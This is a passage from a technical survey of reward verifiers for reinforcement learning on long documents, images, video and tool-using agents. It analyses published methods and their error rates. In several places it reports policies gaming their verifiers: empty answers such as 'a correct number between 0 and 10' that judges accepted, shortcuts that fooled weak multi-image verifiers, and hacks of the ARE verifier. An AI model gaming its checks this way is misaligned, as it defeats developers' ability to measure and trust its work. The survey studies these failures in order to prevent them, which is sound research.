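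Dividing by the original surprise improved the results. When the reward was the plain difference, the policy learned to quote long-winded or obscure text, which had more surprise to remove. An 8B model trained this way scored 32.4 on LongBench v2, slightly below the 32.8 it reached with no quotation reward. With the division, it scored 36.2. Yu and colleagues' headline gain of over 9 points is relative to the model before reinforcement learning. Compared with answer-only training, the gain is about 3.4 points.

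They argue that irrelevant text gets almost no reward because the document doesn't make it more predictable. That is true of text the policy makes up or recalls from memory, but probably not of irrelevant text it copies from the document, since any exact copy becomes easy to predict once the original is in context. In the invoice task, quoting the standard price on page 9 should get about as much reward as quoting the schedule that overrides it. The formula rewards accurate quotation of distinctive text, and only the answer reward can train the policy to choose the right text to quote.

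### Taking the reference from the document

In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove two to eight paragraphs from a document, leave numbered gaps, and give the policy the missing paragraphs in shuffled order. The policy has to assign each paragraph to its gap. The original document is the answer key, so the method needs neither questions nor labels from another model.

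If the policy uses every paragraph exactly once, it earns the share of paragraphs it puts in the right place, so a perfect reconstruction earns 1. Otherwise it earns 0. For example, if the right order is B, A, D, C and the policy gives B, A, C, D, it earns 0.5.

The partial reward matters more as the number of gaps grows. With eight gaps, a random order is perfect once in 40,320 attempts on average, but it places one paragraph correctly on average and so earns an average reward of 0.125. When Xiao and colleagues rewarded only perfect reconstructions, a LLaMA model did about as well as it did with partial rewards, while a Qwen model did much worse.

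The LLaMA and Qwen models were trained on 14,000 documents that averaged 49,000 tokens. On five tasks from RULER, a synthetic benchmark that includes RULER-QA, the LLaMA model's average score rose from 58.8 to 67.1 and the Qwen model's from 68.9 to 72.2. When trained on 30,000 documents, the Qwen model gained nearly 10 points.

Most of these gains came from tasks other than answering questions. The LLaMA model's variable-tracking score rose by about 18 points, averaged over three input lengths, but its RULER-QA score rose by only about 3, to 61.2. The same model reached 80.3 with the passage reward. The paper's comparison table lists the Qwen model at 68.3 on RULER-QA, although the paper's detailed scores average about 66.6. After training, that model's score on one of the two question-answering tasks fell from 70.6 to 65.0 at 128,000 tokens.

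Gains on LongBench v2 were small. The two models reached 33.8 and 30.4, and Chen and colleagues had measured the untrained versions at 33.0 and 30.4. The two teams share two members, so the studies aren't fully independent.

Taking the answer key from the document removes the risk that another model mislabels the evidence, but the original order isn't always the only sensible one. Two functions in a code file, or two entries in a list, may work equally well in either order, but the verifier would accept only the original. A policy might also place a paragraph by matching it to the sentences on either side, without using the rest of the document. Training on the shortest documents didn't improve the Qwen model, so length seems to matter, but this result doesn't rule out local matching.

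### Combining a rule with a judge

Answer-only training can still work if the policy starts out strong enough. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used no passage reward in *QwenLong-L1*, and their 32B model's average over seven document benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 70.7, though part of that gain came from SFT beforehand. In *QwenLong-L1.5*, Tongyi Lab reported a gain of 9.9 points over six benchmarks for a model that had already learned to reason at length. These results don't contradict Proposition 1, because a policy that often finds all the evidence together already has enough successes to learn from. But they show that the claim in Chen and colleagues' title, that long-context reinforcement learning "requires" passage rewards, is too strong.

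Both projects focus on checking the answer. Wan and colleagues first check whether the extracted answer exactly matches the answer key. A judge model with 1.5 billion parameters also checks whether the two answers have the same meaning, and the reward is the higher of the two scores. The judge's input includes the question, the policy's answer and the key, but not the document. Wan and colleagues considered a small model sufficient because comparing two answers is much easier than solving the problem.

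Taking the higher of the rule's and the judge's marks reduces false negatives, since the judge can accept "$24 million" when the rule rejects it for not matching "24.0" in the answer key. It cannot reduce false positives, because a rollout passes if either check accepts it. If the rule accepts 1% of wrong rollouts and the judge accepts 5%, the combination accepts between 5% and 6%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

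*QwenLong-L1.5* replaced exact matching with a looser rule that checks whether the output contains the key. A much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, examines only the answers that fail the rule. Applying the rule first is riskier with the looser rule, because an output such as "either €44.50 or €42.50" contains the right price and could pass without reaching the judge. It would be safer to extract one final answer before applying the rule, or to have the judge review acceptances as well.

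Neither kind of check can fix a doubtful answer key. Wan and colleagues include a problem about a company that issued $300 million of notes at 8% interest on 22 March 2011. The question asks for the offering cost plus the "interest payment in the first year", and the key is $32.4 million, which includes a full year's interest of $24 million. But the first payment was due that October and the second the following April, just over a year after the issue. Someone who counted only the interest due within twelve months would get about $13.5 million in interest and a total of about $21.9 million. Both the rule and the judge would reject that answer, because both treat the key as correct.

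*QwenLong-L1.5* tries to improve answer keys by computing them. For questions that combine figures from several documents, a pipeline extracts the figures into one table, translates the question into a database query and runs it. The arithmetic is exact, but the extraction or translation can still go wrong. The paper also discards any question that a model could answer without its source documents. This filter makes it harder to earn reward from memory and needs no passage labels. It does less to stop guesses that depend on the document, such as picking the most prominent price in a contract.

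For inputs of up to 4 million tokens, the lab trained the model to read one part at a time and keep written notes. Every set of notes receives the same reward, based only on the final answer. Training therefore also reinforces notes that lose a crucial fact if the model then guesses correctly. The trained model still scored 9.5 points higher than the untrained model using the same note-taking system on tasks of 1 to 4 million tokens.

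### When the judge must read the document

A judge that sees only the answer key cannot check whether an answer is based on the document, and it cannot grade questions that have no key. The alternative is to give it the document as well, which takes much more compute. *QwenLong-L1.5* trained on 128 questions at a time, with eight rollouts each and an average input of about 34,000 tokens. A judge that read the whole input for every rollout would process about 35 million tokens per training step. Reading each document once and reusing the computation for all eight rollouts would cut this to about 4.4 million, plus the rollouts themselves. Comparing a short answer with the key takes a few hundred tokens per rollout.

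Yu and colleagues also had limited compute for the fixed model that reads documents, so they tested how much its size mattered. Their 8B policy scored 34.6 on LongBench v2 when a 1.7B model measured the quotations, 36.2 with a 4B model and 36.8 with a 32B model. Size beyond 4B made little difference for this narrow job. But predicting a quotation that appears in the input is much easier than deciding whether an answer is right, so the result is weak evidence of how large a model needs to be to judge answers.

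A judge that reads the document can miss the same evidence as the policy. If both stop at the standard price on page 9, the judge will accept €44.50 because the text appears to support it. Giving the judge only the labelled passages makes its task shorter and easier, but it then can't see any evidence the labels omit. Another option is to train the judge to assess evidence, as Yu and colleagues do in a method called EAPO, but the judge must be retrained alongside the policy, which takes more compute.

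Trusted labels for measuring these judges are hard to get from people. Tongyi Lab found that its annotators struggled to verify answers exhaustively once the text exceeded 32,000 tokens. A developer can instead get some labels by changing the document. If the price on page 47 is changed to €41.50, a judge that accepted the answer €42.50 should now reject it. If its verdict stays the same, it either missed the schedule or ignored it. Developers could test monitors that read long agent trajectories in a similar way, by planting an action instead of changing a price.

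## Checking answers about images and video

An answer about an image may be a number, a line of transcribed text, a box around an object or a whole sentence, so no single rule can grade them all. A correct answer also doesn't show that the policy used the image, just as a correct answer about a contract doesn't show that the policy found the right clause.

### A verifier for each kind of answer

The GLM-V Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used reinforcement learning to train two vision-language models, which take images and video as well as text, on many kinds of task at once. The team's report, *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), lists a verifier for each kind of task.

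| Task | How the verifier marks the answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers within a tolerance; other answers by exact match or a judge |
| Physics and chemistry | As for mathematics, but a judge if the answer has units |
| Charts | Numbers within a tolerance, except years; text by exact match, then a judge |
| Text recognition | Edit distance from the reference text |
| Locating objects | Share of boxes that overlap enough with the reference |
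| General and spatial questions | Exact match, then a judge |
| Guessing where a photo was taken | A judge compares the meaning with the key |
| Operating an interface | Type of action and box overlap; questions by exact match or a judge |
| Video | Exact match or a judge |

The rules have to differ because two strings can match in one task and not in another. "43" and "43.0" are the same number in a mathematics problem, but "43.0" is a wrong transcription of a page that shows "43".

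A tolerance suits values that someone estimates from a chart's axis, but not years. If the correct answer is 2020, even a 1% tolerance would accept any year from 2000 to 2040. A tolerance can also fail on printed figures. In the invoice task, the blurred price of €46.50 looks like €48.50. The two differ by 4.3%, so a verifier with a 5% tolerance would accept the misreading.

For text recognition, the verifier counts how many single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the policy's transcription into the reference. This count is the edit distance $d$, and the reward is

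$$r = 1 - \frac{d}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

If the policy reads "invoice 4307" as "invoice 4301", one of 12 characters is wrong and the reward is 0.92, although the mistake identifies a different invoice. The effect on training depends on the other rollouts in the group. If one of eight rollouts reads the number correctly and seven read 4301, GRPO gives the correct one +2.65 and the others −0.38, exactly as it would with rewards of 1 and 0. But if one of the seven instead returns nothing and gets a reward of 0, the six with the wrong number get about +0.34, so training reinforces the misreading. A developer who needs the number to be right could check it separately by exact match.

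For boxes, the usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the reference box is 100 by 100 pixels and the policy's box is the same size but shifted 20 pixels to one side. They share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.75. The GLM-V report gives its threshold only as a symbol, τ. With any threshold, the reward doesn't change when the policy improves a box that already passes, or improves a failing one by too little to pass. Overlap also depends on box size, so a 4-pixel shift on a 20-by-20 button lowers the overlap as much as a 20-pixel shift on the larger box.

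The same measure works for time in a video. If an event lasts from second 12 to second 22 and the policy answers 10 to 20, the two intervals share 8 of the 12 seconds they cover, so the score is again 0.67. The GLM-V Team gives locating an event in time as an example of a task with clear right answers, whereas a caption for a whole video is hard to grade strictly.

The team also rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank questions where the answer was unique, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

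### Wrong format or wrong content

Before a verifier can grade an answer, it has to find that answer in the rollout. The GLM-V Team tried using a language model to do this. The model worked when the answer was a single number, but made too many mistakes across varied image tasks, especially when the policy's answer was long or repetitive. The team therefore required the policy to put its final answer between two special markers. An answer gets zero reward if it is wrong or outside the markers.

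Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* that this confusion makes trained models brittle when someone rewords the instructions. Their method gives +1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 when the verifier finds no answer where it should be. Suppose a group of eight rollouts receives one +1, four 0s and three −1s.

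| Rollouts | Yes-or-no reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, right format | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.89 |
| 4 wrong, right format | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.38 |
| 3 with no answer in the right place | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −1.13 |

The three-valued reward distinguishes the two failures, but in this group it reinforces four wrong answers for their format and gives the largest penalty to a right answer in the wrong place. Tang and colleagues add a score for meaning, from a fixed model that estimates whether one text implies another. This score may offset some of the problem, but it also brings that model's mistakes into the reward.

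Their own analysis suggests that the confusion is mostly a problem early in training. Let $p_c$ be the share of rollouts with correct content and $p_f$ the share in the right format. If the two are independent, the share of the reward's variance that reflects correctness and not format is

$$\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f\,p_c}$$

If 40% of answers are correct, this share is 75% when half the rollouts follow the format and 97% when 95% do. A developer can reach high compliance by teaching the format first, as the GLM-V Team did with supervised fine-tuning.

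Tang and colleagues tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on seven sets of exam, medical and document questions, then measured how far scores fell when they reworded the instructions. The 7B model's score fell by an average of 2.9 points when trained with ordinary GRPO, 1.1 with GRPO using five different instruction templates, and 0.1 with the full method. The 8B model's score fell by 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5 points.

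The varied templates probably account for most of the improvement. On the exam questions, the 7B model lost 2.3 points after ordinary GRPO and 0.6 with the varied templates alone. Adding the three-valued reward and the meaning score brought the loss to zero, but the paper treats differences under 1.5 points as inconclusive. The paper also says its experiments don't isolate the reward's effect.

A harsher test in the same paper turned multiple-choice questions from MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, into open questions. Scores fell from around 70% to between 21% and 25% for every model, including the untrained ones. Stricter marking may explain part of the drop, but a drop this large supports the GLM-V Team's decision to train on open questions.

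### One weak verifier in a mixed run

Judges give a policy more room for shortcuts than number or text matching does. In one of the GLM-V Team's pilot experiments, after more than 500 training steps, the policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judges accepted both, perhaps because neither answer is false. A numerical comparison would have rejected them because neither gives a specific value. The team recommends testing each verifier on the kinds of output its policy produces, and true but empty answers like these would be easy to include in the tests.

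A poor verifier for one task can also hurt performance on tasks with good verifiers. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes a run with a carefully tuned verifier for science and mathematics but poorly tuned ones for other single-image and multi-image questions. On the single-image questions, the policy changed its outputs in ways that raised the reward without improving accuracy. On the multi-image questions, it repeatedly found shortcuts that fooled the verifier. After about step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped rising and the average over all benchmarks declined. Scores on three science and mathematics benchmarks dropped sharply.

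This kind of spread is plausible because all the tasks update the same weights. The team found that benefits spread too, with training in one domain improving others. But the experiment doesn't fully support the team's conclusion that any weakness in one reward can derail the entire training. Two verifiers were weak at once, so we can't tell from this run how much harm each did or how bad a verifier must be to cause a collapse. A later section discusses how much error training can tolerate in general.

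### What a model learns with the images removed

Even a perfect verifier would not show whether the policy learned anything from the images. To test this, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, used GRPO to train a 3B model, Qwen2.5-VL, for 100 steps on geometry problems. They trained separate versions with the real diagram, a text description of it, no image, or a plain gray image, then tested every version with the real diagrams. The untrained model scored 17.5%.

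| Input during training | Gain when tested with images | Share of the real-image gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 points | 100% |
| Text description | 17.1 points | 72% |
| No image | 13.7 points | 57% |
| Gray image | 12.5 points | 52% |

At 7B, training on gray images recovered 78% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 92%.

The trained models used the test images. When Ye and colleagues removed them, no version scored more than 5 points above the untrained model. The models trained without diagrams had evidently improved at something that helps when a diagram is available. Learning the answer format explains little of this, because on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer, these models still recovered just over half of the gain. Better use of geometry facts is a likelier explanation, though the experiment doesn't show what they learned.

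To find out which visual skills had improved, Ye and colleagues paired images that have the same question but different answers. A model earns credit only if it gets both right, so one that ignores the image and repeats its answer always fails. Training on the geometry problems with real diagrams raised the 3B model's score for reading a value at a marked position by 14.3 points, and training with gray ones raised it by 13.8. The score for finding a named point and then reading its coordinate rose by only 1.8 points, which the researchers count as equivalent to zero.

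Longer training made the 3B model worse at finding named points. In two 400-step runs that also updated the part of the model that processes images, its accuracy at this task fell from 45.5% to about 41% in both, while its geometry score rose to about 44% and 45%. A developer who tracked only the geometry score would have missed the decline. In a separate comparison at 7B, however, training with real diagrams improved this skill by 3.5 points.

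### Making the image necessary

Ordinary GRPO can teach a model to search an image if the model can't answer the questions any other way. Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it before reading its position. In one pair of plots, the lowest point is at (−1, −1) in the first and (6, −1) in the second, so the answer changes from −1 to 6.

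They trained a 7B model on 2,880 such questions about plots with 8 or 12 points, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. On plots with 20 points, its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. It scored zero when tested with gray images. Its accuracy improved by essentially nothing in four runs that used gray images for training instead, each with a different random seed.

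In another set of runs, the researchers kept the images but added a text description that contained the answer. The reward rose as before, but after 30 steps the model's score for finding points from the image alone had risen by only 12, compared with 32 without the description. In the main run, the reward was almost at its maximum by step 13, while accuracy on held-out plots kept rising until step 75. Neither the level of the reward nor when it stops rising shows how well the policy has learned to use the images.

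Training only on these plots made the model worse at ordinary image questions. After 30 steps it scored 41.9% on them, compared with 50.9% for the untrained model. Training on one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions kept that score at 51.9% and still achieved over 80% of the gain in search. Plots of points are also an unusually clean case, because with photographs someone would first have to establish which questions need the image.

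One way to do that is to ask an untrained model each question with and without its image, as *QwenLong-L1.5* did with source documents. The comparison has to allow for guessing. On the multiple-choice benchmark BLINK, a 3B model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without, keeping 83% of its raw accuracy. But guessing would score 37.7%, and the model kept only 27% of its accuracy above that level. On MathVerse's multiple-choice questions, it kept 85% of its raw accuracy and 66% of its accuracy above guessing. Images therefore matter much more on BLINK, even though the raw percentages are similar.

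### When one image out of several is enough

Testing questions with every image removed doesn't catch those that come with several images but need only one. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in 19 public benchmarks with 32,688 items. They first removed items that four models all answered correctly from a single image. Two stronger models then examined the rest, and a person settled their disagreements. One image was enough for 21.2% of the items, and another 3.0% needed no image. Human reviewers agreed with the audit's verdicts only 83% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another, so these shares are estimates.

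The audit did separate questions by how much they depend on a single image. The researchers measured how much accuracy models gain from seeing all the images instead of only the text, and what share of that gain one image provides. Across 23 models, the median share was 78% for the removed items and 18% for those that remained. Even on the remaining items, for three models, 75% to 85% of wrong answers matched an answer that the same model gave from one image, compared with about half for a wrong option picked at random.

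Answer-only rewards did little to change this. Cho and colleagues trained three models on 49,000 multi-image questions. On the audited benchmark, GRPO moved their scores from 40.7 to 41.7, from 58.7 to 57.8 and from 65.7 to 66.7.

Their alternative, CICA, leaves the verifier alone and changes which tokens get the credit. For each token in a rollout, it compares how probable the policy finds that token with all the images and with the single image that best supports it:

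$$\sigma = \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{all images}) - \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{best single image})$$

A token with probability 0.9 given all the images and 0.45 given only the best single image has a $\sigma$ of 0.69. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.94, $\sigma$ is about 0.01. CICA gives tokens with a higher $\sigma$ a larger share of the rollout's advantage, without changing its sign. The three models scored 46.7, 61.3 and 70.6. With the values of $\sigma$ shuffled among tokens, the first model scored only 41.3, so the gain depends on crediting the right tokens.

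CICA needs no teacher model and adds about 9% to the time of a training step. But it relies on the policy's own probabilities. If the policy doesn't use the second image at all, removing that image doesn't change those probabilities, so no token gets extra credit for using it. A correct answer based on only one image also keeps its full reward.

The weak results for GRPO seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who used the same algorithm to teach visual search. The difference may come from the training questions. Ye and colleagues designed questions that required the image. Cho and colleagues collected theirs from 48 existing sources, and the main text describes removing overlaps with the test images but does not mention screening out questions that can be answered from a single image. Running ordinary GRPO on training questions that had passed their audit would help test this explanation.

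### Rewarding locations as well as answers

A developer can also reward the policy for pointing to the right evidence, as the passage rewards did for long documents. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called Argos. As the policy reasons, it writes the coordinates of the objects it mentions. An object-detection model looks for each named object, a second model marks the exact pixels the object covers, and a point scores 1 if it falls inside those pixels. For charts and diagrams, where object detectors do badly, a model trained to point at things replaces the detector. A larger model also scores the reasoning by the probability it assigns to the policy's answer given that reasoning.

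A language model chooses which of these checks to run on each rollout. A wrong answer earns 0, whatever the other scores. For a correct answer, with $R_{\text{loc}}$ as the share of points accepted and $R_{\text{reason}}$ as the reasoning score, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1 + R_{\text{loc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{reason}}}{2.1}$$

A correct answer with three of four points accepted and a reasoning score of 0.8 earns 0.87. With no points accepted, it earns 0.51.

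Under this rule, a policy earns nothing for good pointing if its answer is wrong, so it still learns nothing from a group with no correct answers. As with the passage labels, a teacher's mistake can penalize a correct rollout. If eight correct rollouts point to the same cup, but the detector finds nothing for the one that calls it a "beaker", training penalizes that rollout for its choice of word. The location score also covers only the points the policy writes, so one easy point could earn as much as a complete account of the evidence.

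Checking answers about video takes more teacher models. GPT-4o extracts the policy's claims about moments and longer events, and GLM-4.5V decides whether the frames support each claim. Tan and colleagues use at most 32 frames per video. In a ten-minute video, that is one frame about every 19 seconds, so a brief event may fall between frames, and neither the policy nor the teachers can check it.

The team first trained a 7B model on about 85,000 examples of located reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,500 images and videos. The model's score on CounterCurate, which tests left-right and up-down relations, rose from 61.4 to 85.3. It also completed more simulated household tasks, with gains of 12.8 and 11.7 points on two sets. The paper reports a gain of over 12% on BLINK in its text, but its table shows a rise from 54.4 to 56.0.

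A smaller experiment with about 1,500 training examples suggests that the extra rewards contributed little to these gains. All three versions below started from the same model, which had already been trained on the examples of located reasoning.

| Benchmark | Answer only | Answer and location | Answer, location and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 55.8 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| CV-Bench | 77.5 | 76.9 | 79.5 |
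| CounterCurate | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| HallusionBench | 48.0 | 48.7 | 49.1 |
| Household tasks (Alfred) | 13.1 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| Household tasks (Habitat) | 18.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

Across the experiment's eight benchmarks, the full reward changed scores by −0.6 to +2.0 points compared with the answer reward. Most of the improvement on CounterCurate appeared without the full reward.

Tan and colleagues also offer a proof that combining several noisy teachers suppresses their errors, but it assumes that the random errors are independent, which is doubtful here. The pixel-marking model works from the detector's box, so it inherits the detector's mistakes. An earlier model from the video judge's GLM family wrote most of the policy's first training examples, so the two models may have the same weaknesses.

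### Boxes instead of explanations

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to decide whether an image satisfies a prompt. If the judge rejects the image, it must either explain the error in writing or draw a box around it. A second model, Qwen3-4B, compares a written explanation with a reference explanation. For a box, a program computes the overlap with a reference box.

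The judges were about equally accurate with boxes and with explanations on ViVerBench, a benchmark for this kind of checking, although the paper's abstract claims that boxes outperform explanations. One model scored 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations, and another scored 0.671 and 0.670. The advantage of boxes is speed, since computing a reward took 0.021 milliseconds instead of 20.2 and a training step took about a fifth less time.

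Boxes also keep the second model's errors out of the reward. Zhang and colleagues go too far in claiming that this inherently prevents reward hacking, because a box around the whole image still earns 0.6 if the error covers 60% of it. The reference boxes can also be debatable. If a prompt asks for three apples and the image has two, the missing apple has no obvious location.

The team then trained verdicts and boxes separately. Originally, the judge earned credit for a box only if its verdict was also right. In the new version, it practised giving verdicts on all the images and drawing boxes on a separate copy of the faulty ones. This raised the two models' overall scores to 0.668 and 0.680. For the first model, accuracy on counting tasks rose from 0.527 before any of this training to 0.710, but fell on mazes from 0.490 to 0.441 and on robot tasks from 0.728 to 0.589. Boxes seem to help most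 when the error is a visible object in a definite place.

An accuracy of 0.68 is low for a source of rewards. If the judge were wrong about 32% of good images and 32% of bad ones, and only a fifth of the images were good, nearly two thirds of the images it rewarded would be bad. Zhang and colleagues used the judge to guide repeated edits to generated images, where a wrong verdict affects only one image. They did not test it as a verifier for training a policy.

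## Checking an agent's actions and the state it leaves behind

An agent that uses tools leaves behind a list of calls and a changed environment, and a verifier can check either. *Action matching* compares the agent's calls with a reference sequence prepared in advance. *State checking* uses the final-state checks introduced earlier and ignores the calls.

Action matching tends to reject valid sequences of actions that differ from the reference, while state checking tends to accept any sequence that reaches the target state, even if it also causes damage that the check doesn't cover.

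### The accounting record, checked both ways

Suppose the reference for the invoice task is one call that saves the correct prices, €42.50 and €46.50, to record 118. An agent that saves the agreed price in one call and the charged price in another reaches the same result, but strict matching rejects it for making two calls. Strict matching also rejects an agent that uses the application's import tool instead of the edit form, or one that saves €48.50 by mistake and then corrects it. The developer may want to reject the agent that made the mistake, for example if another program could have read the wrong price and paid the supplier before the correction.

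State checking accepts all three routes, but the errors it catches depend on how much of the database it compares. If it reads only record 118, it passes an agent that corrected that record and also deleted record 119, an unrelated invoice. Comparing the whole database with a saved reference state exposes the deletion. But the application also stores when each record last changed. If the developer prepared the reference state on Monday and the agent saves the record on Tuesday, the times differ. An exact comparison would then reject every run, even a perfect one, and the policy would learn nothing from the task.

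Ignoring all timestamps removes this error but allows a smaller one. The check would miss an agent that deleted record 119 and typed it in again, because only the timestamp would differ. A stricter rule allows a new timestamp on record 118 but no other unrequested change.

| What the agent did | Record 118 only | Whole database, exact | Whole database, no timestamps | Whole database, new timestamp allowed on 118 |
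|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected 118 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Corrected 118, deleted 119 | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Corrected 118, deleted 119 and re-entered it | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Nothing | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

To write the rule in the last column, the developer has to know which fields the application changes by itself. The developer could find many of them by running the reference solution twice and comparing the results. Freezing the clock in each copy of the application would also work, unless the task depends on time.

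Even the strictest of these checks misses mistakes that the agent has since undone and effects outside the database, such as an email to the wrong supplier. A log of actions would show both. A state check that covers the right data can still be too coarse. Zhang and colleagues, who developed *Veritas*, audited existing verifiers and found one for a data-processing task that gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer", because it compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to.

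### How the ARE verifier matches actions

*ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes a platform for simulated environments and a verifier that makes action matching more flexible. The platform's first environment imitates a phone, with 101 tools and apps that include email, messages and contacts. The platform labels each tool as *read* or *write*, depending on whether it reads data or changes it. For each scenario, human annotators recorded the smallest set of write actions that solves it and which of those actions depend on others. The verifier ignores reads because many ways of looking things up can lead to the same correct action.

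To see how it works, extend the invoice task so that the agent must correct record 118, mark it as disputed, and then email the supplier. The verifier would proceed as follows:

1. **Count the tools.** The reference has one edit, one dispute mark and one email. The agent's write actions must have the same counts, so a run that also deletes record 119 fails before the verifier looks at any details.
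2. **Look for matches.** The verifier goes through the reference actions in an order that respects their dependencies. For each one, it looks for an agent action that uses the same tool and has no match yet.
3. **Compare exact arguments.** Values such as the record number and the prices must be identical.
4. **Judge flexible arguments.** For the text of the email, a language model receives the task, the agent's version, the reference version and guidelines for that tool. It decides whether the two versions are equivalent.
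5. **Check the order.** The agent may correct the record and mark it in either order, but must do both before sending the email.
6. **Check the timing.** If the scenario sets a delay, such as ordering a taxi when nobody has replied after three minutes, the action must fall within a tolerance window around the right time.

The run succeeds only if every reference action has a match.

Some scenarios have several turns, and the verifier checks each turn before the next begins. In one, a user asks the agent to request the family's streaming password from their mother. Once the agent reports that it has asked, the environment pauses and the verifier checks the request. If the check fails, the scenario ends. Otherwise, the user asks the agent to forward the password to their father as soon as it arrives. The mother replies by email instead of in the chat, so the agent has to notice the email and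 act on it.

*ARE* argues that matching write actions gives more control than comparing final states. For example, matching actions can distinguish an agent that creates a calendar event correctly from one that puts it in the wrong place and then fixes it. But the verifier assumes that only one set of write actions solves each scenario, so it fails an agent that sends a message through the Messages app if the reference used the Chats app, even if the user wouldn't care. Annotators can prevent this by writing tasks that leave little choice. That is harder with requests collected from real users, who often don't specify the app or the number of steps.

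### The verifier's accuracy, and how policies hacked it

The Meta team tested its verifier on 450 trajectories that people had labelled with the correct verdict. For comparison, the team gave the same language model all the agent's actions and all the criteria at once and asked for a verdict.

| | Agreement with labels | Accepted runs that were correct | Correct runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
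| ARE verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that roughly a third of the trajectories were correct. The judge alone therefore had a false-positive rate of about 33%, compared with less than 1% for the ARE verifier. Both used Llama 3.3 70B, so the improvement came from having programs handle counts, identifiers and order, which left the model to compare only pieces of text.

The 98% probably overstates how well the verifier recognises useful work. Each label was the verdict the verifier should return, so a sensible solution through the wrong app could count as a failure in both the label and the verdict. The trajectories also came from various models attempting the benchmark, so they may not contain the tricks a policy learns when it trains against the verifier.

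Such tricks did appear in reinforcement-learning experiments, where the team saw policies hack the verifier. It responded by having the language model also judge whether the agent's messages made sense overall. This fix suggests that the weakness was in the judged text, where a policy has far more freedom than in a record number. Before trying the verifier on real trajectories, the team had also tested it on reference solutions altered in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. The team notes that these tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated.

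### Keeping the right call while making the task harder

Annotating reference actions by hand is slow. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, COVERT, that generates them instead. A language model first writes simple tasks, each with one tool, one correct call, the tool's output and a final answer. Programs check the format and the arguments, and a judge checks that the call suits the request and that the answer fits the output. COVERT then makes each task harder without changing the correct call.

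| Change to the task | What the agent should do | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Add similar but unhelpful tools | Choose the right tool | Exact |
| Make the request indirect | Work out what the user means | Exact |
| Return the output in another format | Read it correctly | Exact |
| Bury the output in a long log | Find the relevant part | Exact |
| Return an error or wrong content | Report the problem | Judge |
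| Make the request irrelevant to the tools, or omit a required detail | Answer directly or ask for clarification | Judge |

The original call and answer remain correct after the first four changes, so a program can compare the agent's call and answer with the originals, allowing for differences in argument order and data type. For instance, if the request describes Tesla without naming it, the agent must still ask the stock-price tool for "TSLA".

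The original answer is no longer correct when the tool returns "Connection error", because the agent should then report the failure rather than invent a price. A judge model receives the type of change, the correct call and the trajectory, and decides whether the agent did what that situation requires. Xu and colleagues argue that a small model is enough for such a narrow question, and use one with 7 billion parameters. They haven't yet systematically compared its verdicts with people's.

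COVERT's simulated tools are stricter than ARE's apps. They return useful output only for the reference call and a generic error for any other, so an agent can't continue with a reasonable alternative. COVERT's reward is more lenient over several turns because it averages their scores. An agent that gets three of four turns right earns 0.75 for correctness, whereas the same run would fail under ARE's verifier.

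Training with GRPO raised a 14B model's overall scores on two tool-use benchmarks, from 56.5 to 59.9 on BFCL v3 and from 53.0 to 59.3 on ACEBench. For a model already fine-tuned on 1.5 million tool-use examples, the same training raised the scores from 59.5 to 62.1 on BFCL v3 and from 48.8 to 61.8 on ACEBench.

The gains were largest on skills that COVERT's changes target. On BFCL v3, the 14B model's score for recognising when no tool fits a request rose from 69.3% to 81.2%, but its score for recognising when a tool does fit fell from 83.3% to 72.2%. That fall may amount to only two questions, since 83.3% and 72.2% are consistent with an 18-question test. Still, a reward for declining unsuitable requests could teach a policy to decline too often, so a developer should track both scores.

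Scores fell on BFCL's longer, multi-turn tasks, from 15.6 to 14.9 for the 14B model and from 10.0 to 8.8 for the 7B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their environment, which doesn't simulate how one action changes what later actions can do. Its tools return fixed outputs, so an agent can't learn from them how to manage a changing database.

### Rewarding intermediate steps

When a long run gets only one reward, GRPO gives the same credit to a crucial edit and a pointless command. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards for parts of the run. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan in stages, such as finding the faulty file, repairing it and testing the repair. A language model turns the plan into formal conditions that should hold before and after each stage, then assigns each of the agent's later steps to a stage.

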